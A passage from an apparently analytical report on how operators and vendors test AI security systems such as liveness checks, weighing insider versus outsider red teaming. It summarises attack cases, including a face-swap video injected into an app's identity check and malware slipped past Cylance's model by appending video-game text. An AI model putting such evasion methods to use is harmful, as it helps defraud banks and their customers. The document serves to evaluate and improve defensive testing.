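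Respondents can also overstate their worry. Grosse and colleagues included a made-up attack in their questionnaire, which would supposedly delete a model before anyone had trained it. Respondents rated it well below the real attacks, but some still said they were highly concerned about it.

### Attacks people have seen

In the same survey, 24 of the 139 respondents (17.3%) reported a circumvention of their AI systems. When asked to describe the worst case, only five (3.6% of all respondents) described an attack on machine learning. Two of those five were image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, which the respondents doubted anyone had caused on purpose. Others described data breaches, or intruders who used the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Nine gave no usable description, so the true number could be higher than five.

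Five of the 12 people in the study by Kakkad and colleagues had come across security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. Even if the 12 had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for this proportion would run from 15% to 72%.

Gartner (2025), a research and advisory company, surveyed a larger sample of 302 cybersecurity leaders in North America, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia-Pacific. It found that 62% of organisations had experienced a deepfake attack and 32% an attack on an AI application through its prompts. The 62% includes deepfakes that deceived staff as well as those that exploited automated processes. An organisation that received one phone call faking its chief executive's voice would count, so the figure doesn't measure how many face or voice checks were attacked.

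All these figures depend on somebody noticing the attack. None of the 21 people Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored their models for attacks. Some watched for falling accuracy, which might reveal a large attack but would probably miss a single impostor whom a liveness check had accepted.

### Whether anyone tests

Siva Kumar and colleagues reported in 2020 that 22 of the 25 organisations that answered didn't secure their machine-learning systems. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, apparently because it counts three government bodies that gave no satisfactory answer. Neither figure measures how many organisations test their systems, since an organisation can have defences that it never tests, or run tests and fix nothing. But the paper does list red teaming among the gaps in industry practice, and names Facebook as the first company to start an AI red team.

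Grosse and colleagues asked respondents which security measures their organisation used, from a list that included "security testing". They analysed only the number of measures each organisation had, so the paper doesn't show how common testing is. Organisations tended to have more measures if they had already experienced a circumvention, thought an attack was likely, or were further along in using machine learning.

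Even a published count of "security testing" would have been hard to interpret, because a company that scans its servers could truthfully report security testing without ever trying to fool its model. In the 2023 interviews, some of the 21 participants had security teams that ran penetration tests on their infrastructure, but only one participant had proactively tested a model against attacks designed for machine learning.

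Another participant promised colleagues a treat if they could break his model. This is an inexpensive, informal kind of red teaming, but people who type in whatever occurs to them are unlikely to find the attacks that a specialist would.

### What stops people from testing

Many of the barriers described in the 2023 interviews come from how companies divide the work. Machine-learning staff and security staff often had little contact. One manager, who built models for a bank, said the two teams "live in two different sets of worlds". He still assumed the security team would deal with any attack first, although ordinary security measures don't stop a customer from extracting private data by querying a model.

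Responsibility was also unclear. Asked who should protect the models, participants named security programmers, web developers, the IT department and the owner of the company. In the 2020 study, one organisation expected its cloud provider to supply models that could withstand attacks. An operator that buys a liveness check could easily make the same assumption about its vendor. (Unclear responsibility also held up repairs at TSA.)

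Participants also complained about a lack of ready-made tools, and none of the 21 knew of any they could use. But Siva Kumar and colleagues had listed three toolkits for testing models three years earlier, so at least part of the problem was that participants hadn't heard of the tools that existed.

Time and money were also short. One participant, a defence contractor, estimated that a company would need three or four very expensive specialists and millions of dollars a year. Others objected to defences that reduce accuracy, particularly in finance, where a less accurate model loses money. That objection applies more to fixes than to tests, but an owner who won't accept any fix has little reason to test.

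#### When there is a red team

Having a red team removes some of these barriers but creates others. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed said that testing started only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before release. Fixing a serious problem that late requires expensive rework and delays the product.

One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day of an exercise that the team should let the defenders win. Another tester described an attack on weather-prediction software in which the team paused the sensors that supplied its data. Managers ordered the team to stop, and the defenders could not fix the flaw because it lay in the system's basic design. Both testers worked for outside contractors, so hiring outsiders doesn't remove the pressure to hold back.

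The red teams were often small and junior. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. More than half of the participants had less than a year's experience of red teaming, which could make it harder for them to tell a product director that a launch should wait.

Some testers worked through lists of banned words supplied by a manager or the government. One list had 4,000 to 5,000 entries. Testing from a list suits an organisation that mainly wants to satisfy a regulator. An employee of an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst. A bank that tests its liveness check only with the fakes in a published standard may also be just working through a supplied list, even if its intentions are better.

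Knowing a system well can also limit what internal testers look for. One interviewee, a university researcher, said that testers who know how developers trained a model look for the faults that training suggests and become less creative, though this may be an outsider's impression. Another tester's manager told the team to skip attacks already documented online because the engineers would have fixed them. That is a reasonable way to look for new weaknesses, but it doesn't check whether the known attacks still work.

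These interviews mostly concern chatbots and image generators that might produce harmful content. Failure is easier to define for a face login system, which may make test findings harder to dismiss. The pressure not to delay a launch is probably similar.

#### Have the barriers changed?

The 2026 paper by Kakkad and colleagues suggests that several older barriers persist. About two-thirds of respondents thought that security measures would mainly affect a model's accuracy. Convenience and money also mattered, though less than ethics. Respondents suggested hiring security experts, training machine-learning engineers, and getting the two groups to work together, which also points to a shortage of skills. One respondent recommended purple teaming.

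Unclear responsibility doesn't appear in the results, but it wasn't on the short list of factors that the researchers asked people to rate. Tools may be a smaller obstacle than before, or a different kind of obstacle. Of 15 testers in the 2025 interviews, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on them. The complaints were that the tools were inaccurate and didn't fit the work well.

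### Polls by companies that sell protection

Security vendors publish newer figures than academics do, and they benefit if readers feel unprepared. Most of their polls measure worry or experience:

- McConvey (2026), in *Deepfakes are overwhelming businesses unprepared to deal with AI threat*, reports a finding from Pindrop, which sells protection against voice fraud, that 93% of leaders fear they are unprepared. This is a measure of worry, whoever the leaders were.
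- SAS's *Study* puts the share of organisations that are firmly ready for deepfake fraud at 7%. The respondents were anti-fraud professionals, 26% of them in government and the public sector and 23% in banking and financial services. SAS sells software for detecting fraud.
- Modulate (2026), which sells voice-analysis software, surveyed 154 US professionals online in September 2025. Two-thirds were evaluating tools to detect AI voice fraud, and nearly half weren't confident in their ability to detect it. "Evaluating" could mean attacking a trial copy or reading a brochure.
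- IRONSCALES, an email security company, surveyed 500 IT professionals at organisations with 1,000 to 10,000 employees. In the previous 12 months, 55% of the organisations had lost money to what they believed was deepfake or AI-voice fraud.
- Tandem (2026) polled 85 people from financial institutions during a webinar about deepfakes. A quarter reported a suspected or confirmed attempt at AI impersonation, and 21% didn't know whether there had been one.

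The last two polls are difficult to reconcile. More than half of the organisations in one had lost money to deepfake fraud within a year, but only a quarter of those in the other knew of any attempt. The respondents came from different kinds of organisation, and the polling companies may have defined deepfake fraud differently. Neither percentage is a reliable estimate for organisations in general.

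Tandem is the only one of the five to report on testing. Most of the institutions polled hadn't tested their response to a deepfake in a realistic scenario. But the poll was about staff exercises, such as talking through what to do about a cloned voice on the phone, not attacks on a face or voice check. In the same report, Tandem recommends software it sells for managing incidents and training employees.

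### The missing figure

None of these studies gives a reliable figure for how many operators test their AI access controls, or shows how often they test, whether insiders or outsiders do the work, or what share of the findings gets fixed. The closest figure comes from a study of machine learning in general, in which one of 21 participants, a freelancer on Upwork, tested a model. That isn't a sound basis for estimating how many banks test their liveness checks. The true share could be far higher than 5%, because banks have stronger reasons to test than a company that forecasts sales.

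A useful survey would sample at random from a list of operators, such as licensed banks or certified identity services. With 400 replies, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, if those who refused were similar to those who replied. Refusals could be a serious problem, given that two multinationals turned down Bieringer and colleagues.

The questions would also have to be specific, because an operator could answer "Do you test your AI security tools?" with a vague yes. It would be better to ask for the date of the last test attack on the liveness check, who carried it out, which attack types they used, how many findings are still open, and how many fixes have passed a retest. An operator that keeps good records could answer in a few minutes, and researchers could report an inability to answer as a result.

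The authorities that oversee threat-led tests of large financial firms in the EU may already have some of the relevant data. They could count how many of those tests included a face or voice login and how many of the resulting findings are unresolved, then publish the totals without naming any firm.

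## Vendors' reports, outside checks and the limits of self-testing

Vendors publish more about their testing than operators do, since a good result helps them sell. A bank choosing a liveness check may have little to read besides the vendors' own reports. Three identity-verification companies, iProov, Incode and Mitek, have described attacks by their own testers or by testers they hired.

### iProov's attack on an unnamed app

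iProov (2025) announced in December that MITRE had added the face-swap attack by iProov's red team to the ATLAS catalogue. The team had injected the fake video into a financial app's identity check. iProov named neither the app nor the maker of its liveness check, and PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry doesn't either.

The target was probably another vendor's product, since iProov uses the case to warn against liveness checks that haven't passed the European injection test, and its own product has passed. If so, the exercise doesn't show how well iProov's product resists the same attack. iProov also didn't say how many attempts the team made, whether the app's owner had agreed to the test, or whether anyone fixed the weakness.

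iProov described the publication as "independent, third-party validation" of the weakness, but neither its announcement nor the entry mentions MITRE repeating the attack. In the announcement, a MITRE vice-president praises organisations that share data and doesn't discuss the result. MITRE evidently thought the case worth including in its catalogue, which is a much weaker endorsement.

The accounts also differ on whose identity was used. iProov says its tester logged in under a fictitious identity, but in the catalogue entry the researchers used a victim's. Impersonating a real person is usually harder because the fake has to match a genuine photo. SecurityBrief US's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) places the attack in a test environment, which may not have had the fraud checks that protect real accounts. PromptRiskDB's *Case studies* dates the exercise to 1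 October 2024, more than 14 months before the announcement, so the vendor could have replaced the model since.

iProov says the case shows why active liveness checks are "particularly vulnerable". One success against one app can't show that without a comparison with passive checks. In DHS's RIVR tests, a larger share of active than of passive products kept attacks within the limit, though those were presentation attacks.

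Malware researchers at vendors also publish this kind of work. Dark Reading's *Researchers Bypass Next-Generation Endpoint Protection* describes how two researchers at Deep Instinct got known malware past several commercial detectors, which they declined to name. They said they did the research to protect their own product, but the article doesn't report how that product performed.

### Incode's zero bypasses

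Incode hired the security firm SocialProof Security to attack its identity checks. Incode advertises "zero mobile bypasses" across 13 attack types on the web page for its *Independent Adversarial Penetration Testing Report*.

SocialProof also attacked the version that runs in a web browser, according to Biometric Update's *Incode mobile identity verification posts zero bypasses in adversarial testing*. Deepfakes had "mixed outcomes" against this version, and injection attacks succeeded repeatedly until Incode fixed the weaknesses. The browser version then passed a retest. If a bank offers customers both versions, an attacker can choose the weaker one.

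*Why Your IDV Vendor Needs Adversarial Testing* (Sottil, 2026), written on Incode's behalf, describes the test without mentioning the browser failures or the number of attempts. SocialProof made just over 110 attempts. Even if all of them had been on mobile, there would have been only eight or nine for each attack type, and that many attempts without a success is compatible with an attack success rate of up to about 30%. Some attempts were on the browser version, so the mobile result rests on fewer attempts and is weaker still.

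By comparison, the laboratory that certified Incode's liveness check tested far fewer types of attack, but tested each much more thoroughly. It made 900 attacks, 150 with each of three types of fake on each of two devices, according to Biometric Update's *Incode aces iBeta Level 3 biometric PAD test*.

Incode gave SocialProof a test account and told it to try to break the product. The test was meant to imitate a "moderately capable external attacker", so it doesn't show how the product would fare against specialists who spend months on one method. Incode says the testers had "no stake in the outcome", but a firm that sells security tests has an interest in being hired again.

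Sottil concludes that "real customers get through and fraudsters don't". An attack test can't show that real customers get through, because a product that rejected everybody would also have had zero bypasses.

Incode deserves some credit for naming the testers and publishing a report that includes the browser failures. A buyer should ask for that report rather than rely on the headline.

### Mitek's standing team

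Mitek, which owns the liveness vendor ID R&D, has a permanent team that attacks its face, voice and document checks. The team grew out of an internal hacking competition. Mitek calls it a "Purple Team", but most people would call it a red team because its members mainly attack and don't build the defences.

The team attacks each major model update, makes its own test data, and works separately from the scientists who develop the models. Managers use its findings to decide whether to release a model. This is a sensible arrangement, and it avoids a problem described by many of the testers interviewed in China, who said they were called in only when the software was finished.

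But Mitek gives no results, such as how many attacks succeeded, how long the repairs took, or whether the team has ever stopped a release. It also doesn't say who manages the team. If that person is also responsible for getting products out on time, the team may find it hard to recommend a delay.

Mitek credits the team with helping its products do well in independent evaluations. ID R&D's passive product did well against fakes in DHS's RIVTD tests, but that result can't show how much the team contributed.

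### What outsiders found in Cylance's antivirus

In July 2019, two researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber found a serious weakness in CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to identify malicious programs. The model was biased towards a particular video game. When the researchers added text from the game to malware, the product usually rated the malware as harmless.

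According to their post, quoted in the AI Incident Database, this worked on all of the top ten malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. SC Magazine's *Cylance Protect AV vulnerability patched* gives a figure of about 85%, from an official vulnerability note. SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that the analysis, the attack and the post together took about a week.

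SC Media traces the bias to Cylance's programmers, who had exempted some of the game's files, perhaps to prevent false alarms. If that is right, Cylance's staff had a large advantage over Skylight, because they knew about the exemption, while the researchers had to take the product apart to find it. Before release, owners should test every exception they make for honest users as a possible way in.

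Cylance learned of the weakness on 18 July, the day the researchers published it, according to its statement in CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Affected* (2019). The center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) lists the product as vulnerable before 21 July, so a fix was available within about three days.

According to Integrity360's *BlackBerry Cylance Resolution on Bypass Disclosure*, Cylance added controls against tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Because these changes did more than block text from one game, they probably helped against similar attacks that used other text. But a retest by Skylight would have been better evidence than Cylance's own statement that the weakness was "fully remediated".

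SecurityWeek quotes Cylance as saying that the attack worked "in limited circumstances", which is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 85% to 90%. The company may have meant that its other layers of protection could still stop some of the malware once it ran.

Skylight didn't warn Cylance before publishing, because its researchers didn't consider the bypass a software vulnerability. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) responded by asking researchers to contact it directly. An internal team could have found the same weakness without giving criminals a three-day head start.

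### Evolv's two test reports

Hiring an outside tester doesn't guarantee an independent account of the results. In 2021, the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Evolv's weapons scanner at a stadium in Ohio. NCS4 produced a short public report and a longer private one, which Evolv offered to customers and prospective buyers who agreed to keep it confidential.

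IPVM, a security research company, received the longer report by mistake after making a public records request, according to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*. IPVM shared it with the BBC, which published the main findings in *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*.

| | Public report | Private report |
| --- | --- | --- |
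| Length | 25 pages | 52 pages |
| Detection of metal weapons | One average score, 2.7 out of 3 | Eight separate scores |
| Large knives | No separate result | 1.3 out of 3; missed 42% of the time in 24 walkthroughs |
| Very small pistols | No separate result | 92% detected |
| Evaluators' comments on knives | Left out | Advice to be fully transparent with customers |

The 2.7 was an average across eight categories of weapon, so good results for the others hid the poor one for large knives. A scanner that scored zero for large knives and full marks for the other seven categories would still have averaged 2.6. The tested scanner's overall score of 2.84 also covered routine features, such as whether its indicator lights worked.

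The private report was based on a small test. The scanner missed 10 knives in 24 walkthroughs, which gives a 95% interval of about 22% to 63% for the true miss rate. IPVM gives an overall detection rate for knives of 53% and NBC Chicago gives 58%, but a test this small couldn't distinguish between those rates. Even at the lower end of the interval, the scanner would miss about one knife in five, which would worry a school that had bought it to find knives.

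Evolv influenced the wording of NCS4's report. BBC News describes a draft in which an Evolv employee had deleted the conclusion that "knives were not consistently detected". IPVM reports that an Evolv vice-president changed "will produce" to "may produce" in a warning about false alerts from large harmless items, such as laptops. NCS4 hadn't tested those items, although laptops were a known source of false alarms in schools.

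Evolv said it never asked for changes to the scores, and that publishing the details would help people get weapons past its scanners. NCS4 said Evolv could only suggest edits, and that the evaluators approved any changes to their own comments. But NCS4 also said its exercise lacked the controls needed to validate a product. Evolv had advertised the exercise as "third party validation", so its advertising was misleading even if nobody changed a score.

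According to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), the FTC alleged that Evolv had called NCS4 "fully independent" without disclosing that Evolv had helped design the test, worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings, and sponsored lunches at NCS4's conferences. No court ruled on these allegations, because Evolv settled.

The court order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) requires Evolv to support what it says about tests with evidence from qualified people who worked objectively and used methods their profession accepts. The order doesn't require those people to be outsiders, so a well-run internal test could qualify.

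Evolv also had to let some schools cancel their contracts. The order excluded schools that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying, presumably because they could judge the product for themselves.

In a statement in SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, Evolv said the FTC hadn't challenged the "core efficacy" of its products. That's a generous interpretation, since one of the two counts concerned false and unsupported claims about how well the scanner worked.

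Evolv agreed to pay investors $15 million to settle allegations that it had misled them about subjects including its testing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026). The settlement still needed a judge's approval in April 2026.

The digital-rights group EFF reports that a New York trial of the scanners produced 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans and found 12 knives and no guns. If every knife set off an alarm, about one alarm in eleven was for a weapon. These figures don't include missed weapons. To count those, the city would have had to search people who hadn't set off an alarm or send testers through with weapons.

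Evolv also made disputed claims of validation in Britain. According to Silicon UK, Evolv said a government security agency had tested its system, but the BBC found that the agency doesn't do that kind of testing. Evolv then said a private company, Metrix NDT, had "tested and validated" the system using the agency's standards. Metrix said it had tested the system but hadn't validated it. When a vendor claims outside validation, a buyer should ask the outside organisation what it did.

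### Thirteen defences that failed a second test

Academics can also miss weaknesses in their own work, even when they publish everything. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-evaluated 13 published defences against evasion. The developers had already tried adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each defence's design, but Tramèr and colleagues still got past all 13 defences.

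The original researchers knew their defences better than anyone and had full access to the models, but many of their attacks failed because they hadn't adapted them well enough to the defence. Tramèr and colleagues had to work out a suitable attack for each defence, and warned that no automatic tool could replace that work.

The re-evaluation is strong evidence that people can test their own defences in good faith and still overestimate them. It can't show how often this happens in commercial products, because it covered research prototypes, which the team chose to represent a variety of methods rather than at random.

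### How the arguments hold up

Critics of self-testing argue that insiders share the assumptions of the people who built the system. The 13 defences support this, and Cylance's exemption for a game may too, if nobody at the company saw it as a weakness. But most of the researchers who broke Gmail's file-type model had helped create it. They may have found this easier because they had already said publicly that they hadn't designed the model to withstand attacks, so they had less to lose than a team that has advertised its product as secure.

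Testers' careers and their employer's sales give them reasons to go easy on the systems they test. The TSA's airport teams reported higher detection rates than its travelling teams, and one red team's boss hinted that it should let the defenders win. The three vendors' published accounts fit the same pattern. iProov described a successful attack on an unnamed product, Incode put its mobile result in the headline, and Mitek published no results. This doesn't prove that their testers held back, since they may have written frank internal reports that customers never saw.

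The Evolv case shows that a vendor can influence an outside test in much the same way. The evaluators worked for a university that didn't sell scanners, but Evolv could approve the criteria, comment on drafts and limit who read the full results. Knowing who controlled the final text may therefore help a reader more than knowing who employed the testers.

Insiders may also choose too narrow a scope. A vendor's team can test a liveness check thoroughly but never call the bank's helpdesk. Outsiders can make the same mistake. NCS4, for example, skipped the harmless items most likely to cause trouble in schools. The client usually defines the scope for both internal and outside tests.

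Supporters of self-testing argue that insiders have better access to the systems. Skylight didn't need Cylance's help, but Cylance's product ran on customers' computers, where researchers could study it for as long as they liked. A liveness model on a vendor's server is much harder to examine from outside. After Google added a secret key to Gmail's model, outsiders couldn't be sure that the public copy had the same weaknesses.

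Insiders can also test more often. A team like Mitek's can attack each major update, whereas a hired firm normally has only a few weeks. Insiders know about exemptions, old app versions and recovery procedures that an outsider might never hear of.

Only a system's owner can fix its weaknesses, and owners sometimes use this to defend self-testing. But they can also fix weaknesses that outsiders find, as Cylance did within days. Finding a weakness internally doesn't guarantee a repair either. TSA left nine of its testers' findings unresolved, some of them for years. The owner's ability to make repairs is a reason for testers and engineers to work well together, whoever employs the testers.

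These cases can't show whether insiders or outsiders find more weaknesses, because outsiders like Skylight publish their successes, while an internal team's best work often leads to a repair that nobody announces. Neither group usually reports tests that find nothing.

### Rules on who may test

DORA limits self-testing but does not ban it. The FMA's non-binding guide *Digital operational resilience testing* and the European Commission's regulation explain how the rules vary by firm and by test.

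| Test or firm | Who may test |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary tests of a firm's systems | Independent insiders or outsiders, with no conflicts of interest |
| Threat-led tests at significant banks | Outsiders only |
| Threat-led tests at other firms that must do them | Insiders, but outsiders for every third test |
| A threat-led test with a mixed team | Counts as a test by insiders |

"Significant" is a legal category for the euro area's most important banks, which the ECB supervises directly. A firm that uses internal testers for threat-led tests needs its authority's approval. The authority must also check that the firm has enough dedicated resources and has avoided conflicts of interest in designing and carrying out the test.

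Threat-led tests normally take place every three years, so a firm that uses internal testers whenever it can will have an outside test only every nine years. A bank might replace its liveness check several times in that period. The yearly tests of critical systems don't guarantee an outside check either, because internal testers can do those too.

The rule on mixed teams stops a firm from adding one consultant to its own team and calling the result an outside test. It also has a drawback, since a mixed team could combine insiders' knowledge with outsiders' freedom to criticise. A firm can get some of the same benefit in an outside test if its control team gives the testers "leg-ups" (help or information).

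The Commission also sets minimum requirements for outside testers. The manager needs five years of experience in penetration testing and red teaming, and at least two other testers need two years each. The team must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments, and the firm must supply five references. Testers also need insurance and can't work for an intelligence provider that is helping to defend the same bank.

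None of these requirements concerns AI, so a team could meet all of them without ever having made a deepfake or attacked a malware-detection model. A bank that wants its face login tested should also ask for examples of that work. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission allows firms to hire testers who don't meet every requirement, provided the firms reduce and record the resulting risks. That could help a bank whose best candidates are specialists in face-swapping but new to finance.

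One control in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for US federal systems, calls for an independent person or team to carry out penetration tests. NIST includes this control in the baseline for high-impact systems. Independent testers are those with no real or apparent conflict of interest in developing, operating or managing the system. NIST's guidance on assessments allows independent assessors to come from another part of the same organisation.

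Under NIST's definition, a separate internal team could qualify as independent if its managers had no responsibility for the product. DORA would still count that team as internal, however well the firm separated it. DORA's test is easier for an authority to apply, because checking who employs the testers is easier than checking whether they have a conflict of interest. NIST's definition addresses conflicts of interest more directly, including those of outside consultants, who have reasons to defend a system they helped design.

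### What outside testers miss

Outside testers have limits of their own. In *2024 FaceTec SDK Blackbox Engagement* (2024), the security firm Praetorian reports that 17 days of testing for the liveness vendor FaceTec turned up one low-risk issue and nothing more serious. Praetorian states that its findings apply only to those dates, because the product will change. The term "blackbox" also suggests that its testers had no access to the product's internal workings, including code that FaceTec's own engineers could have examined.

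Another letter, from the laboratory BixeLab, reports 48 injection attempts against FaceTec's product, none of them successful. It says the result applies only within the scope of the tests, which used devices and tools chosen in advance. If the attempts were independent and of a single type, the true success rate could still be as high as 6%. The attempts included several types, so the upper limit for each type is higher. The letter still gives buyers more information than a bare statement that a product passed.

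Both letters appear on FaceTec's website. Clients naturally publish good results, so published letters from outside testers can look better than the testers' results as a whole. A client who receives a bad report can fix the weaknesses, ask for a retest and publish only the second letter.

A client can reduce these problems in the contract. For an outside test of its face login, the invented bank could ask for the following:

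| Term | What it prevents |
| --- | --- |
| The bank gives the testers its internal records, including failed attacks and exemptions | Spending most of a short test rediscovering what the bank already knows |
| The testers choose some of the attack types | Testing only what the bank expects |
| The testers decide the final wording, and the bank's comments go in an appendix | Deleting an awkward finding from a draft |
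| Any public summary gives attempts and successes for each version and attack type | Advertising the mobile result and leaving out the browser |
| The testers repeat successful attacks, and try variants, after a fix | Relying on the vendor to declare its own repair complete |

Outside testers who read the bank's records may adopt its assumptions. The bank could withhold the records for the first week so that the testers form their own ideas first. It could also change firms every few exercises to bring in people with different methods. Each new firm should start by repeating some of the previous firm's attacks, so that the bank can compare the two firms' results.
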